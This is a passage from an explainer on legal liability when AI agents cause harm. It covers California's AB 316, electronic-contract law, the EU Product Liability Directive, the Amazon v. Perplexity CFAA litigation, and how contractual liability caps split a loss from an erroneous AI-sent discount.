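California has written the same idea into a statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove her case, and the defendant may still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was partly at fault. With seven parties involved, that last argument is likely to take up most of the case, and whoever has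 the better logs will have an advantage.

The statute clearly covers the model developer, the software company and the employer. Whether it covers a tool platform is less clear. The platform could argue that it only carried a message and did not develop, modify or use the AI. A plaintiff could respond that the platform is part of the system because its tools determine what an agent can do.

American contract law also covers whether the employer has to honour the offer. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a program can form a contract with a person even if nobody on the program's side reviewed its actions. The employer therefore can't void the deal merely because no human saw the email, but it could still rely on the ordinary rules about mistakes. If it had never given a discount above 5 percent, and Acme knew this, a court might well decide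 that Acme should have recognized an error.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement in national law, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the user installs it or reaches it online. The manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if it doesn't comply. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract.

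Although the directive is broad, it wouldn't help the employer, because only natural persons can claim under it. It covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses such as an unwanted discount. It would help someone whose personal AI assistant deleted her family photographs through a storage connector, but only if she couldn't restore them for free.

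The directive is also relevant to the dispute over STDIO. It exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the defects that software introduces. The law therefore places responsibility on the company selling the finished product, much as Anthropic did. No court has ruled on whether Anthropic's own kits count as non-commercial.

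### What Amazon v. Perplexity leaves open

An application may object to an agent that its users have authorized. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025 because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on Amazon for users signed in to their accounts. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. The court found Amazon likely to win because Amazon hadn't authorized the access, regardless of what its users had permitted, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

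The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. The statute punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorization, and the court held that the person here was the user. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent.

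Comet runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* says the court's reasoning depended on this. A tool platform's own servers send the request to Gmail or Salesforce, so the ruling doesn't clearly protect it. For most connectors this may never matter, since Google and Salesforce offer an interface for such requests and take part in the sign-in. It could matter for a connector that uses a website whose owner has told it to stop.

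Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint, and now says that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what the company told the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In the latest ruling, a federal judge dismissed some of the amended claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the case may continue, so Amazon still has to prove its remaining claims.

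The August decision is not a ruling on who is responsible for agents, though it is often read as one. The court said it was not establishing a new legal regime for them and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* concludes only that a developer isn't automatically responsible for what its agent does. The court also didn't decide whether a user's permission is enough when the application's owner objects, because its analysis stopped at the question of who had accessed the site.

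Law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that if the user is the one who acts, she could also be the one who gets sued. He notes the court's remark that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. He also expects courts to look closely at how much each provider does, so a company that does enough to help its users' agents could become the legally responsible party, though nobody knows how much help that would take.

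### Where the contracts leave the loss

Between companies, liability will usually depend more on the contract than on any of these laws. Commercial software contracts commonly limit what the seller has to pay, often to the fees from the previous twelve months, and exclude lost profits. Many set a higher limit for breaches of confidentiality or data protection.

Suppose the employer pays the software company $2,000 a month for the sales assistant, the software company pays the platform $500 a month, and both contracts cap liability at a year's fees. Suppose also that a fault in one of the platform's tools caused the discount, and that the employer has to honour it and loses $60,000. The employer can recover at most $24,000 from the software company, which can recover at most $6,000 from the platform. If both recover the maximum, the employer bears $36,000 of the loss, the software company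 $18,000 and the platform $6,000. If the contracts treat the discount as a lost profit, the employer may bear all of it.

The caps also give the platform less reason to prevent such faults, apart from its wish to keep its customers. A breach like Composio's puts more pressure on a platform than one bad email does, because many customers can bring claims, and even capped claims add up.

A large employer can negotiate a higher liability cap. It should also ask for the right to see the platform's and the software company's logs, because without them it can't show which company was at fault. A small employer will mostly have to accept the standard terms, but it can still avoid this loss by having the salesperson approve any email that mentions a price.
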